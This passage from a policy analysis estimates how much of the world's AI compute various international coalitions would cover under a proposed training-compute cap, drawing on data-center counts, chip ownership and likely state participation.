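TRG's figures cover the ten countries in its ranking, grouped by region. For the United States and the European Union, they are within about 5 percent of the total for existing and planned clusters combined, and nearly 30 times the total for existing clusters alone. TRG therefore almost certainly counted planned clusters as built. The figures match less closely for the rest of the world, perhaps because TRG used a different version of the list or kept its less certain entries.

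China ranks low for the same reason. The list has little information on planned Chinese projects, so TRG's figure for China is close to the total for its existing clusters. The ranking in effect compares the compute other countries hope to have by 2030 with the compute China was known to have in 2025.

In July 2025, the existing clusters on the list outside the United States, China and the European Union totaled about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the UAE had only part of that. Even allowing for the many clusters the list missed, the UAE had far fewer than 23 million.

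Voronoi, a data graphics website, says that ten countries "operate" 496 clusters with the power of 79 million H100s. Those are the column totals of TRG's table, so Voronoi repeats the error and does not confirm the result.

### Europe

Europe 2031 puts the share of world AI compute in Europe, including the United Kingdom and Norway, at about 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. Five percent of the world total of 39 million H100-equivalents is about 2 million.

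The project's own power figures point to a lower share by the end of the year. It puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing 2.2 times a year, and Europe's at about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026:

World capacity at the end of 2026: 30 × 2.2 = 66 GW

Europe's share: 2 ÷ 66 ≈ 3 percent

A range of 3 to 5 percent, or 1.2 million to 2 million H100-equivalents, seems reasonable. Europe 2031 warns that its list of sites may include projects that never get built and may miss AI chips in ordinary data centers, but says these errors should partly cancel out. The range is consistent with the Federal Reserve's data, which give the European Union alone about 4 percent of the capacity in known clusters in mid-2025.

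Most of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordic countries, where hydropower is plentiful. It is owned by governments, European cloud companies and American ones, and the American share is unclear. Compute can also be in a different country from its owner. Nscale, a British company, has 30 megawatts operating at Glomfjord in Norway and has designed a 230-megawatt site at Narvik, according to its *AI Infrastructure*. It also owns the 32,000 H100-equivalents at Sines in Portugal that Microsoft uses.

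TRG lists six clusters in the United Kingdom, with a total of 120,000 H100-equivalents and 99 megawatts. Some of that capacity is probably unbuilt, given how TRG treated other countries. TRG's figures for Germany and Finland probably also include unbuilt capacity, because they add up to 123,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 85,000 that Federal Reserve staff counted as existing in the entire European Union.

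Governments own most of Europe's scientific supercomputers. The largest for AI is JUPITER at Jülich in Germany, which State of AI's *Compute Index* ranks just below an American cluster of 24,000 H100s. The Federal Reserve's series for the European Union supports an estimate of about that size, since it rises by the equivalent of 26,000 H100s in June 2025, when JUPITER first appeared in the public supercomputer rankings.

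Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* reports that the European Commission's "AI Factories" would add up to 25,000 H100-equivalents to existing public supercomputers, while its planned "AI Gigafactories" would have at least 100,000 each. One gigafactory would have more compute than all the European Union's known clusters had in July 2025.

### Malaysia and Singapore

The largest documented site in this group of countries is in Malaysia and is already operating. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the campus, in the southern state of Johor, has 584,000 H100-equivalents and 473 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Its computing capacity is 1.5 percent of the world's stock. If the whole campus worked on one training run at half its rated speed, the run would reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, in about 40 days.

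The campus grew very quickly:

| Date | Buildings operating | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 34,000 | 50 MW |
| January 2026 | 6 | 282,000 | 240 MW |
| October 2026 | 10 | 584,000 | 473 MW |

The last row is partly a projection. In April 2026 the final four buildings looked mostly complete, and Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity. The number of chips is also an estimate, inferred from the power supply, so some of the halls may be half empty if the tenants could not get enough Nvidia chips.

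Nobody has publicly identified who owns the chips. DayOne, a data center company based in Singapore, runs the campus, but its tenants may have brought their own hardware. Unknown ownership is a bigger problem for a treaty here than in Texas, because Malaysia could be hosting half a million H100-equivalents whose owner is subject to another government. Some of Johor's compute serves Chinese developers, including a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

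Another Malaysian project involves companies from several countries. According to Pacific Forum, an American policy institute, the Malaysian company YTL and the Chinese data center company GDS jointly developed a large site with Nvidia Blackwell servers. One of its customers is Sea, a Singaporean company with some Chinese shareholders.

Johor's boom comes partly from shortages across the strait in Singapore, which imports both water and power (Fortune, 2025). Singapore's government rations new data centers and awards capacity to companies that apply for it. DayOne won its first Singapore site that way, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *DayOne breaks ground on first Singapore data center*. Singapore probably hosts far less AI compute than its role in the trade suggests, because companies based there often put the machines in Malaysia or Indonesia.

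### South Korea, India and Japan

The most prominent figures for South Korea and India describe planned capacity, so they are not useful for estimating what a treaty would cover today. TRG gives South Korea 5.1 million H100-equivalents and 3 gigawatts. Europe 2031 lists a single announced Korean project of 3 gigawatts, which could account for the whole amount. India's total of 1.2 million H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts also seems to reflect planned projects, since Europe 2031 lists three there, of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts.

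TRG's top ten can't be used to set an upper limit on Japan's compute, because the cluster list missed big commercial sites in Asia. Japan is not in the top ten, so it must have had less on the list, even with its plans included, than tenth-placed Germany's 51,000 H100-equivalents. But Malaysia is also missing from the top ten, although Nusajaya alone now has more than eleven times Germany's figure.

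State of AI's figures for individual machines are too old or too small to help much. One SoftBank cluster in Japan has about 2,000 of Nvidia's Ampere chips, the generation before the H100. Singapore's national supercomputing centre has 352. An A100, the main Ampere chip, does about a third of an H100's work, so the two machines are equivalent to roughly 600 and 110 H100s.

If Europe has 1.2 million to 2 million of the group's 7 million H100-equivalents and Nusajaya has 0.6 million, about 4.4 million to 5.2 million remain for the rest of Malaysia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, the Gulf, Canada, Australia and the group's other countries. That is more than China has, and public sources identify the sites of very little of it.

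### Countries with a large enough cluster

For a training cap, a country's total compute matters less than whether it has a single large cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data center, whether or not a network links them, so a large site may contain several clusters. At Nusajaya, the four newest buildings average about 75,000 H100-equivalents. One building would be enough for a cluster of 10,000, but a cluster of 100,000 would need two networked together. Each of the first two buildings at Stargate UAE would exceed 100,000 by itself.

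| Host | Largest site or cluster with a known size (H100-equivalents) | Above 10,000? | Above 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Nusajaya, 584,000 | yes | yes, if two buildings share a network |
| UAE | Stargate UAE, 253,000 due in December 2026 | expected | expected |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's Nvidia expansion, 68,000 or more | expected, if at one site | no |
| European Union | Sines, 32,000 | yes | planned |
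| United Kingdom | six clusters totalling 120,000, some perhaps unbuilt | probably | unconfirmed |
| South Korea | plans of up to 3 GW | unconfirmed | planned |
| India | plans of up to 3 GW | unconfirmed | planned |
| Japan | SoftBank's Ampere cluster, about 600 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Singapore | national supercomputing centre, about 110 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |

Two hosts outside the table also have, or probably have, clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle's site at Batam, Indonesia, has 84,000. The 30-megawatt site at Glomfjord, Norway, would hold about 37,000 if Nscale filled it with Blackwells, and probably more than 10,000 even with older chips.

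The "unconfirmed" entries in the 10,000 column are more likely to reflect missing information than missing chips. A cluster of that size takes about 4,000 Blackwell chips and 8 megawatts, which is small for a commercial data center. It would also take only 0.03 percent of the world's stock, so it would be surprising if South Korea, India or Japan did not have one.

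## Which states would be likely to join and which to hold out

Whether these hosts would join a treaty depends on what their leaders believe about AI, so "likely party" can mean two things. It can mean a government that would probably join under its present policy, judging by its statements and the agreements it had signed as of late 2026. It can also mean a government that would probably join only if its leaders came to fear advanced AI as much as the treaty's drafters do, which is the situation the proposals assume.

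The two definitions give very different lists. On present policy, almost no states are likely to join. None of the United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, India, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia appears to have endorsed a numerical limit on training. If their leaders shared the drafters' fear, most of the eight would probably join.

### Principles that governments have signed

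In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. All of the eight except Russia, which did not attend, signed the summit's declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the risks, but did not agree to any limits.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China, India and the European Union signed a statement on inclusive and safe AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. A refusal to sign is therefore hard to interpret, because a government may want either a stronger or a weaker text.

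The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI in September 2024. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it exempts national security. It does not limit the size of the models that companies can train.

| Government | Examples of general principles it has endorsed | Nearest approach to a binding limit |
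|---|---|---|
| United States | Bletchley, Council of Europe convention | agreement with China on military uses |
| China | Bletchley, Paris | agreement with the United States on military uses |
| European Union | Bletchley, Paris, Council of Europe convention | legal duties above 10^25 FLOP, but no prohibition |
| United Kingdom | Bletchley, Council of Europe convention | governing party's 2024 promise of domestic rules for the most powerful models |
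| India | Bletchley, Paris | none known |
| Russia | its own United Nations draft | none known |
| United Arab Emirates | Bletchley | conditions on American chip licences, none of them about training |
| Saudi Arabia | Bletchley | none known |

The European Union is the closest to having a training cap. It already requires extra paperwork and testing for models above a threshold, but a cap would require it to ban training above that threshold.

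Governments have discussed a new binding treaty on autonomous weapons more than on any other AI topic. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that a large majority of states favour action. When the General Assembly first voted on such a resolution, in December 2023, about 150 states voted in favour, but five of the eight governments that matter here did not. India and Russia voted against it, and China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia abstained.

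### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, they agreed in Beijing in May to launch an official dialogue on AI. In Washington in September, they added a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify.

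The American and Chinese governments used different names for their talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts describe the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

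The November meeting in Shenzhen produced the most specific commitment so far. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that covered only nuclear weapons. The agreement restricts military use of AI but does not limit the size of the models anyone may train. Bessent added that American companies needed to keep their technological lead.

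Trump has fairly clearly opposed limits on AI development. Before the September summit he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. In Shenzhen he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. If "globalist" is accurate, he was objecting to international rules in particular, but a training cap would conflict with his position under either account.

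On the same trip, Trump also said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He evidently doesn't reject every rule, but supporting unspecified guardrails is far from accepting a training ban that would stop every leading American company.

Xi is more open to regulation, at least in public. In September he said that humanity should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". That is compatible with a cap, but also with much weaker measures, and he has not proposed a limit on training. In Shenzhen he urged other economies to adopt AI more widely and offered $20 million for regional cooperation on digital technology and other matters. On this record, China might join a cap and the United States would hold out.

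American policy could change before a treaty is ready. The Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, and public concern about AI has grown. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, and a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### A divided vote at the United Nations

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote two resolutions on AI, one drafted by the United States and one by China. That consensus had gone by November 2026, when a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a United Nations press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) gives 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

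This vote is a poor guide to which states would accept a cap. The draft leaves out military uses and, as reported, concerns human rights and the United Nations' role in discussing AI, not the amount of computation a developer may use. Russia sponsored it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The United States and the European Union objected to it, although the EU regulates AI more strictly than most of the draft's supporters do.

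The vote is more useful as evidence of what many governments resent. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Kommersant that the supporters wanted a digital future not dictated by a few countries and corporations. He had an interest in describing them that way, and some may have had other reasons. But a treaty written and run by the United States and China could easily provoke the same complaint.

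### If leaders feared advanced AI

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Their argument is about what would happen if it did, and it has three premises:

1. The United States and China must both join, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries and either could overtake the other during a pause.
2. A coalition that included both would draw in nearly all other states, because the two have so much influence and are ahead in AI.
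3. Benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure would reward membership, and sanctions would put pressure on states that still refused.

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition that is worried enough either to bring in other potential developers or to suppress their work, so the argument does not depend on every state joining. Such a coalition would start with about four fifths of the world's AI compute on its territory.

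### Whether both great powers would join

The treaty clearly needs both countries, but it is uncertain whether fear would be enough to make them sign. A president who believes that the winner of the race would lose control of its own AI, and that everyone would then die, has no reason to want to win. Each side would also want the other bound, so it would prefer a joint halt to halting alone.

That reasoning works only if both leaders fear the same thing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers the possibility that a large lead in AI gives its holder a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that expects such a lead would gain little even from mutual monitoring, although the government trailing it might welcome the monitoring. The United States leads in compute, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. An American president who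 feared Chinese AI more than AI in general would probably hold out.

China's incentives are mixed. An identical cap for China and the United States would suit China, which has fewer chips, because it could no longer fall further behind. Yet China has consistently refused to discuss three-way cuts in nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It may similarly prefer to catch up in compute before negotiating. Its incentive to stay in a treaty would also weaken as it learned to make its own advanced chips, because losing access to foreign chips would hurt it less.

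Even two willing governments can fail to agree on inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests. Daley expects AI to be harder in one respect, because the data that prove a training run was small enough can also reveal how a country's best laboratories work. He therefore analyses a weaker agreement, in which each side must declare any run above a threshold and allow it to be monitored, but may continue the run. Governments that would never accept a cap might agree to these terms.

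### Whether other states would follow

The second premise is strongest for countries that depend on American chips, Chinese trade or both. In a post on states that stay outside, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that most countries with many AI chips are in this position. The Gulf states are a particularly clear example. If the United States made its export licences conditional on joining the cap, the Emirates would have to join or leave much of their planned campus empty.

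Small states have a reason to wait. Members have to monitor the countries that have not joined, and this is most expensive at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the cost. Small countries would bear the largest cost relative to their economies, and they also have the least intelligence capability. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that the founders, above all the United States and China, do the early monitoring and that richer members help to pay for the rest. That seems sufficient, because the sums would be small for the founders and a state with no large clusters can join late without doing much harm.

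The incentive to profit as a haven is more serious. If most of the world banned large training runs, a country that still allowed them could attract developers, researchers and investment. Its companies might sell better models than competitors inside the treaty, and would lobby against joining. Companies in member states would then have grounds to complain about unfair competition, so reluctance to take part could spread. A member might also secretly move forbidden research to the haven.

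Under the proposed agreement, members would ban imports of AI services from any haven, meaning a state that stays out and hosts banned research. They would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or assist such research anywhere, and a researcher who moved to a haven could face arrest. The import bans should deter a government that mainly wants money, because they would close the largest markets to it. They would do much less to deter a government that wants a military advantage and doesn't need to sell anything.

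A country that hosts developers avoiding the cap is also in danger from whatever they build, so a government that fully shared the drafters' fear would not want to host them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team nevertheless expects companies outside the agreement to push AI development close to the danger point, because they would collect the profits while the whole world bore the risk. The second premise therefore holds only if fear is widespread among governments, or if there is enough pressure to bring in those that aren't afraid.

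Pressure on Russia has limits. It has continued its war in Ukraine even though Western sanctions bar most Russian businesses from trading with the West. Joint pressure from the United States and China would be much harder to resist, since Russia's economy has depended on China. But the draft's last resorts, cyber operations and seizing or destroying hardware, would be extremely dangerous to use against a state with nuclear weapons.

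### Chips as the reward for joining

Under the third premise, members could buy AI chips and use the coalition's clusters for approved purposes, while outsiders could do neither. The threat of exclusion is credible because few companies supply the chips and their components. Even high-bandwidth memory comes mostly from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An outsider's existing chips would also wear out and become obsolete, so its position would get worse each year.

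Access to chips, the reward for joining, is worth most to a country that has few of them and wants to run existing models. It is worth less to a country that already hosts hundreds of thousands, and least to one that wants to train above the cap, since membership would forbid that training. The offer is therefore most likely to attract the states whose absence would matter least. Holdouts have more reason to join as their chips age, but this happens slowly, and a government that expects its chips to lose value also has a reason to use them quickly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a state might rush to build superhuman AI if it thought it could succeed before anyone stopped it.

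The terms for leaving could also put states off. A withdrawing state would have to help neutralise its large clusters over 12 months, and it could still face sanctions or attack if it then pursued superhuman AI. These terms protect the treaty, because without them a member could collect chips legally and then leave with them. But signing would mean giving up an important option more or less permanently, and a cautious government might refuse for that reason alone.

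Taking these arguments together gives a rough comparison:

| Government | On present policy | If leaders feared advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | holdout | likely party, if it feared AI more than it feared China |
| China | possible party, but has endorsed no cap | likely party, if the United States joined |
| European Union | nearest to a likely party | likely party |
| United Kingdom | possible party | likely party |
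| India | probable holdout | probable party, for access to chips |
| Russia | probable holdout | uncertain |
| United Arab Emirates | probable holdout | likely party, under American pressure |
| Saudi Arabia | probable holdout | likely party, under American pressure |

The right-hand column is a judgement about a situation that has never existed. The other entries depend on those for the United States and China.

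### Coalitions without China, or without either great power

A coalition of democracies would be easier to form than one that includes China. Its members already share intelligence, and they trust each other's courts and inspectors more than China's. Together with Taiwan, they control nearly the whole supply chain for advanced chips, so they could cut off outsiders' supply without China's cooperation.

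The best-known plan of this kind, from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, would speed up AI development rather than cap it. Democracies would secure their chip supply, scale up AI quickly and hold back their adversaries. Once ahead, they would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. A coalition could instead accept a cap while denying China chips, but its members would be limiting their own training while a Chinese company caught up. They would probably insist on a clause letting them resume training if that happened, so the cap would last only as long as their lead.

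China could respond by organising its own group. It formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships are not a treaty bloc, but they suggest that some countries could turn to China if a Western coalition refused them chips.

Middle powers could also begin without China, and without waiting for the White House to change its mind. European countries, Canada, Japan and South Korea might bind themselves first, test inspection methods on their own data centers and invite others later. Apart from any fear of AI, they have a motive to avoid having terms dictated to them by the big powers. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Reuters that the lesson of the Shenzhen summit was "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer".

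A middle-power coalition's best leverage is the supply chain. The Netherlands and South Korea could together stop ASML, SK Hynix and Samsung from supplying countries that rejected the cap. Doing so would also harm the coalition, because its members rely on American chips and cloud services, many rely on American troops, and the three companies would lose their largest customers. It would not affect the chips that the United States already has. Since all countries other than the United States and China together host at most 18 percent of the world's AI compute, a middle-power treaty is more plausible as a first step or a bargaining position than as a working cap.

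### The few states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants participation at least as wide as that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. That treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. All of these except South Sudan have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea.

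Membership therefore looks almost complete by number of states, while four of the nine nuclear powers are outside. Counting weapons gives a similarly reassuring figure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for January 2025 put India at 180 warheads, Pakistan at 170, Israel at 90 and North Korea at 50:

180 + 170 + 90 + 50 = 490 warheads

490 ÷ 12,241 worldwide ≈ 4 percent

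Those 4 percent are enough to destroy many cities. The countries outside the treaty stayed out or left in order to have what it forbids. Countries that held out of a training cap would probably also have a greater than average interest in large training runs.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was in one way easier to negotiate than a training cap would be, because it let the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. Even so, China and France did not join until 1992. A training cap would have no such exemption and would demand the most from the countries with the most compute. That might make India more willing to join, since it has always objected to the nuclear treaty's division between states that may have the bomb and those that may not. But the United States would still have far more chips and the best existing models, so India might see a similar division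 in a cap.

The treatment of outsiders has been uneven too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as models for dealing with states that defy a ban. The sabotage delayed Iran's program, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions that made it poorer. India gained access to civilian nuclear trade in 2008 without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the United States wanted it as a partner. If Washington made a similar exception for a friendly state with a lot of AI chips, the main reward for joining a training cap would be a much weaker incentive.

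Taiwan would need a special arrangement under either kind of treaty. The MIRI Technical Governance Team names it as a key participant because of its chip factories, but Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and Beijing would object to its signing as a state. There is a precedent in nuclear inspections, since international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear plants under an agreement that involves the United States, even though Taiwan is not recognised as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

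## How much of the world's compute each coalition would cover

If each chip counts towards the country where it stands, a treaty's coverage is simple to calculate:

Coverage = the sum of the parties' shares of the world's stock

Uncovered remainder = (100 percent − coverage) × the world's stock

The shares below come from Epoch AI's customs method, which attributes 72 percent of the world's AI compute to the United States, about 10 percent to China and 18 percent to everyone else. They are shares of the 39 million H100-equivalents projected for September 2026.

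### Five coalitions by location

For a treaty between the United States and China alone, the sum goes like this:

72 + 10 = 82 percent covered

0.82 × 39 million ≈ 32.0 million H100-equivalents covered

0.18 × 39 million ≈ 7.0 million outside

If the same shares applied to the end-2025 stock of 20.2 million, about 3.6 million would be outside. The American share was probably closer to 69 percent at that date, which would raise the amount outside to 4.2 million.

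Adding Europe, Japan and South Korea takes some guesswork, because Epoch AI's summary of the customs data does not divide the 18 percent among countries. Europe has 3 to 5 percent of the world's stock, so 4 percent is a fair middle value. After subtracting Europe and the large Nusajaya site in Malaysia, about 4.8 million H100-equivalents remain for all the other hosts. If Japan and South Korea have a quarter of that, they add 3 percent; a tenth would add 1 percent, and a third would add 4 percent.

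| Coalition | Coverage | Covered | Outside | Outside, on the end-2025 stock | Coverage if China has 7–11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 72 + 10 = 82% | 32.0 million | 7.0 million | 3.6 million | 79–83% |
| Those two with Europe, Japan and South Korea | 82 + 4 + 3 = 89% | 34.7 million | 4.3 million | 2.2 million | 86–90% |
| All states except China | 72 + 18 = 90% | 35.1 million | 3.9 million | 2.0 million | 89–93% |
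| All states except the United States | 10 + 18 = 28% | 10.9 million | 28.1 million | 14.5 million | 25–29% |
| Middle powers without either | at most 18% | 7.0 million | 32.0 million | 16.6 million | 17–21% |

A treaty that every state except China joined would cover more compute than a treaty between only the United States and China, because China has 3.9 million H100-equivalents and the other countries outside the United States have 7.0 million together. However, the compute left out of the first treaty would be under a single government that could in principle direct it at one project, whereas the compute left out of the second would be spread over dozens of countries. The largest known site in those countries has about 0.6 million H100-equivalents.

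Adding Europe, Japan and South Korea to a treaty between the United States and China would raise coverage by 7 percentage points and cut the uncovered share by almost two fifths. The last few points are harder to get. To reach 99 percent, a treaty could leave out at most 390,000 H100-equivalents, and Nusajaya in Malaysia alone has an estimated 584,000. Even if Malaysia were the only country outside the treaty, coverage would be about 98.5 percent.

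The middle-power figure is an upper bound that a real coalition is unlikely to reach, because it assumes that every state other than the United States and China joins, including Russia, India and the Gulf monarchies. Europe, Japan and South Korea alone would cover about 7 percent of the world's AI compute, or 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

### How far the figures could be off

China's share affects every row of the table. It could be from 7 to 11 percent, based on Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, and the effect on each coalition depends on where the chips are if they are not in China. If China has only 7 percent and the other 3 points are in the United States, a treaty between the two still covers 82 percent. If those 3 points are in Malaysia or Singapore, it covers 79 percent. The last column shows the lowest and highest coverage across these cases.

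The uncertainty is proportionally largest when China is the only holdout, which would leave between 2.7 million and 4.3 million H100-equivalents uncovered. The uncertainty makes almost no practical difference for a coalition without the United States.

China has a tenth of the world's compute but, according to 何, 18 percent of its chips. The larger chip share doesn't change how much a cap on computation would cover, but it means more work for inspectors, who would have to account for all of those chips.

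The size of the world's stock affects how much compute each coalition would leave out, but not the percentage it would cover. The total of 39 million H100-equivalents is a projection, with a plausible range of about 32 million to 42 million. Given that range and the uncertainty about China's compute, a treaty between the United States and China would leave out between 5.4 million and 8.8 million H100-equivalents.

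One published figure points to a larger stock. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, relays an Epoch AI estimate that more than 60 very large data centers had the capacity of about 12 million H100s in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's deployed compute:

12 million ÷ 0.27 ≈ 44 million

The projection for mid-2026 was only 31.5 million. The most likely explanation is that some of the 60 sites are still under construction, so the 12 million includes chips that had not yet been installed, while the 27 percent refers to chips already running. If the 44 million were right, the remainders in the table would be at least 11 percent too low, and a treaty between the United States and China would leave at least 7.9 million outside instead of 7.0 million.

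The larger count, which includes stored chips, is safer because a holdout could soon install them. There is also a case for counting only chips that are running. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, as Epoch AI assumes, about 32 million H100-equivalents were running in September 2026, and a treaty between the United States and China would not have covered 5.8 million of them.

### The same coalitions by ownership

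American companies own roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in other countries, about 10 percent of the world's stock. Counting by ownership moves those chips from their hosts to the United States:

United States: 72 + 10 = 82 percent

China: 10 percent

Everyone else: 18 − 10 = 8 percent

The American figure is within the range of 74 to 85 percent implied by ownership data for the end of 2025. The Chinese figure is about twice the 5 percent that Epoch AI reports for Chinese companies, because it includes smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. The calculation leaves out foreign-owned chips in the United States, which are probably less than 2 percent of the world's stock.

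The table assumes that American companies own ten eighteenths of the chips in Europe, Japan and South Korea, the same fraction as in other foreign countries. That leaves about 3 of the 7 points for Europe, Japan and South Korea locally owned. The estimate for American chips abroad could easily be double the true value, so the last column repeats the count with half as many of those chips.

| Coalition | By location | By ownership | Change, in points | Outside, by ownership | By ownership, with half as many American chips abroad |
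|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 82% | 92% | +10 | 3.1 million | 87% |
| Those two with Europe, Japan and South Korea | 89% | 95% | +6 | 2.0 million | 92% |
| All states except China | 90% | 90% | 0 | 3.9 million | 90% |
| All states except the United States | 28% | 18% | −10 | 32.0 million | 23% |
| Middle powers without either | at most 18% | at most 8% | −10 | 35.9 million | at most 13% |

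Counting compute by the owner's home country instead of by location raises the share covered by coalitions that include the United States, unless they already include the countries where American companies keep their chips abroad. It lowers the share covered by coalitions without the United States. The share rises most for a treaty between the United States and China, because American and Chinese companies own more than half of the compute in the countries outside it.

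The gain from chips hosted outside the treaty is less secure than the rest of the coverage, because a host could keep inspectors out or seize the chips. A treaty between the United States and China would probably cover 82 percent of the world's AI compute whether or not the hosts cooperated, and up to 92 percent for as long as they did.

The losses are also smaller than they look. If every state except the United States joined, American-owned chips in Frankfurt or Johor would still be in member states, whose governments could inspect them or cut their power. The coalition could not count on the companies' help, because US law would not require them to obey the cap and the US government might tell them to resist.

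Neither way of counting accounts for the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, which came to about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If every state except China joined, most of those chips would be in member states and covered by the treaty, so Chinese developers could no longer use them for large training runs. If only the United States and China joined, most of the chips would be in countries outside the treaty. The treaty would then depend on China to control the developers and on the United States to control any American companies that rent the chips to them.

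### The claim that two countries hold 90 percent

People often say that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the world's AI compute. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) describes AI infrastructure as "largely controlled by just two nations" but gives no percentage.

The 90 percent figure most likely comes from a list of GPU clusters that Epoch AI has since discontinued. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which describes the list, charts each country's share of total performance. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent and China 15 percent, which add up to 90. This evidence is circumstantial, because no chain of citations links the figure to the list.

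The New York Times reported in June 2025, drawing on research at Oxford University, that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organisations used for AI work. This figure is a share of data centers rather than compute, so a small site counts as much as a huge one. It also leaves out companies that use their chips only for themselves.

If the cluster list is the origin, the claim had weak support even in 2025, because the list missed most of the world's AI compute. The total was also sensitive to the version of the data. Federal Reserve staff used the same list for July 2025, and their figures for existing clusters give a lower share:

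United States and China: 1.4 million + 0.36 million = 1.76 million H100-equivalents

All countries: 1.76 million + 0.09 million + 0.20 million = 2.05 million

1.76 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 86 percent

The staff treat the Chinese number as a lower bound. If the list included only half of China's clusters and nearly all of those elsewhere, the combined share would be 88 percent. But the list also omits clusters in other countries, so correcting for all the omissions could raise or lower the combined share.

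On the newer customs data, the 90 percent claim is too high for the chips located in the two countries and about right for the chips their companies own. The claim implies that an agreement between the two would leave out 3.9 million H100-equivalents, but closer to 7 million are in other countries.

### Chips without a named owner

These percentages include every chip on a party's territory. Inspectors can apply the cap only to chips they know about, so actual coverage is lower. How much lower depends on the amount of undeclared compute, which no one has measured directly.

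The nearest thing to one is a count of chips with no publicly identified owner. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to particular companies. That is 78 percent, and it leaves 4.5 million:

| Group | H100-equivalents | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | legal imports and Huawei chips, not broken down by customer |
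| Other owners | 3.36 million | smaller cloud companies, research institutes, ordinary businesses, government-backed projects and some unknown buyers |

The Chinese group consists of chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sold openly. Epoch AI put them in one category and left the split between Alibaba, ByteDance and the rest for later work. Much of the second group belongs to well-known firms that are too small to list separately. The 4.5 million figure is therefore not an estimate of hidden chips.

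Epoch AI also has no legal powers and relies heavily on what industry analysts publish for free. Treaty inspectors could demand sales records from five chip designers, and chip owners would have to declare their chips when their country joined. These records and declarations would identify the owners of many currently untraced chips within weeks.

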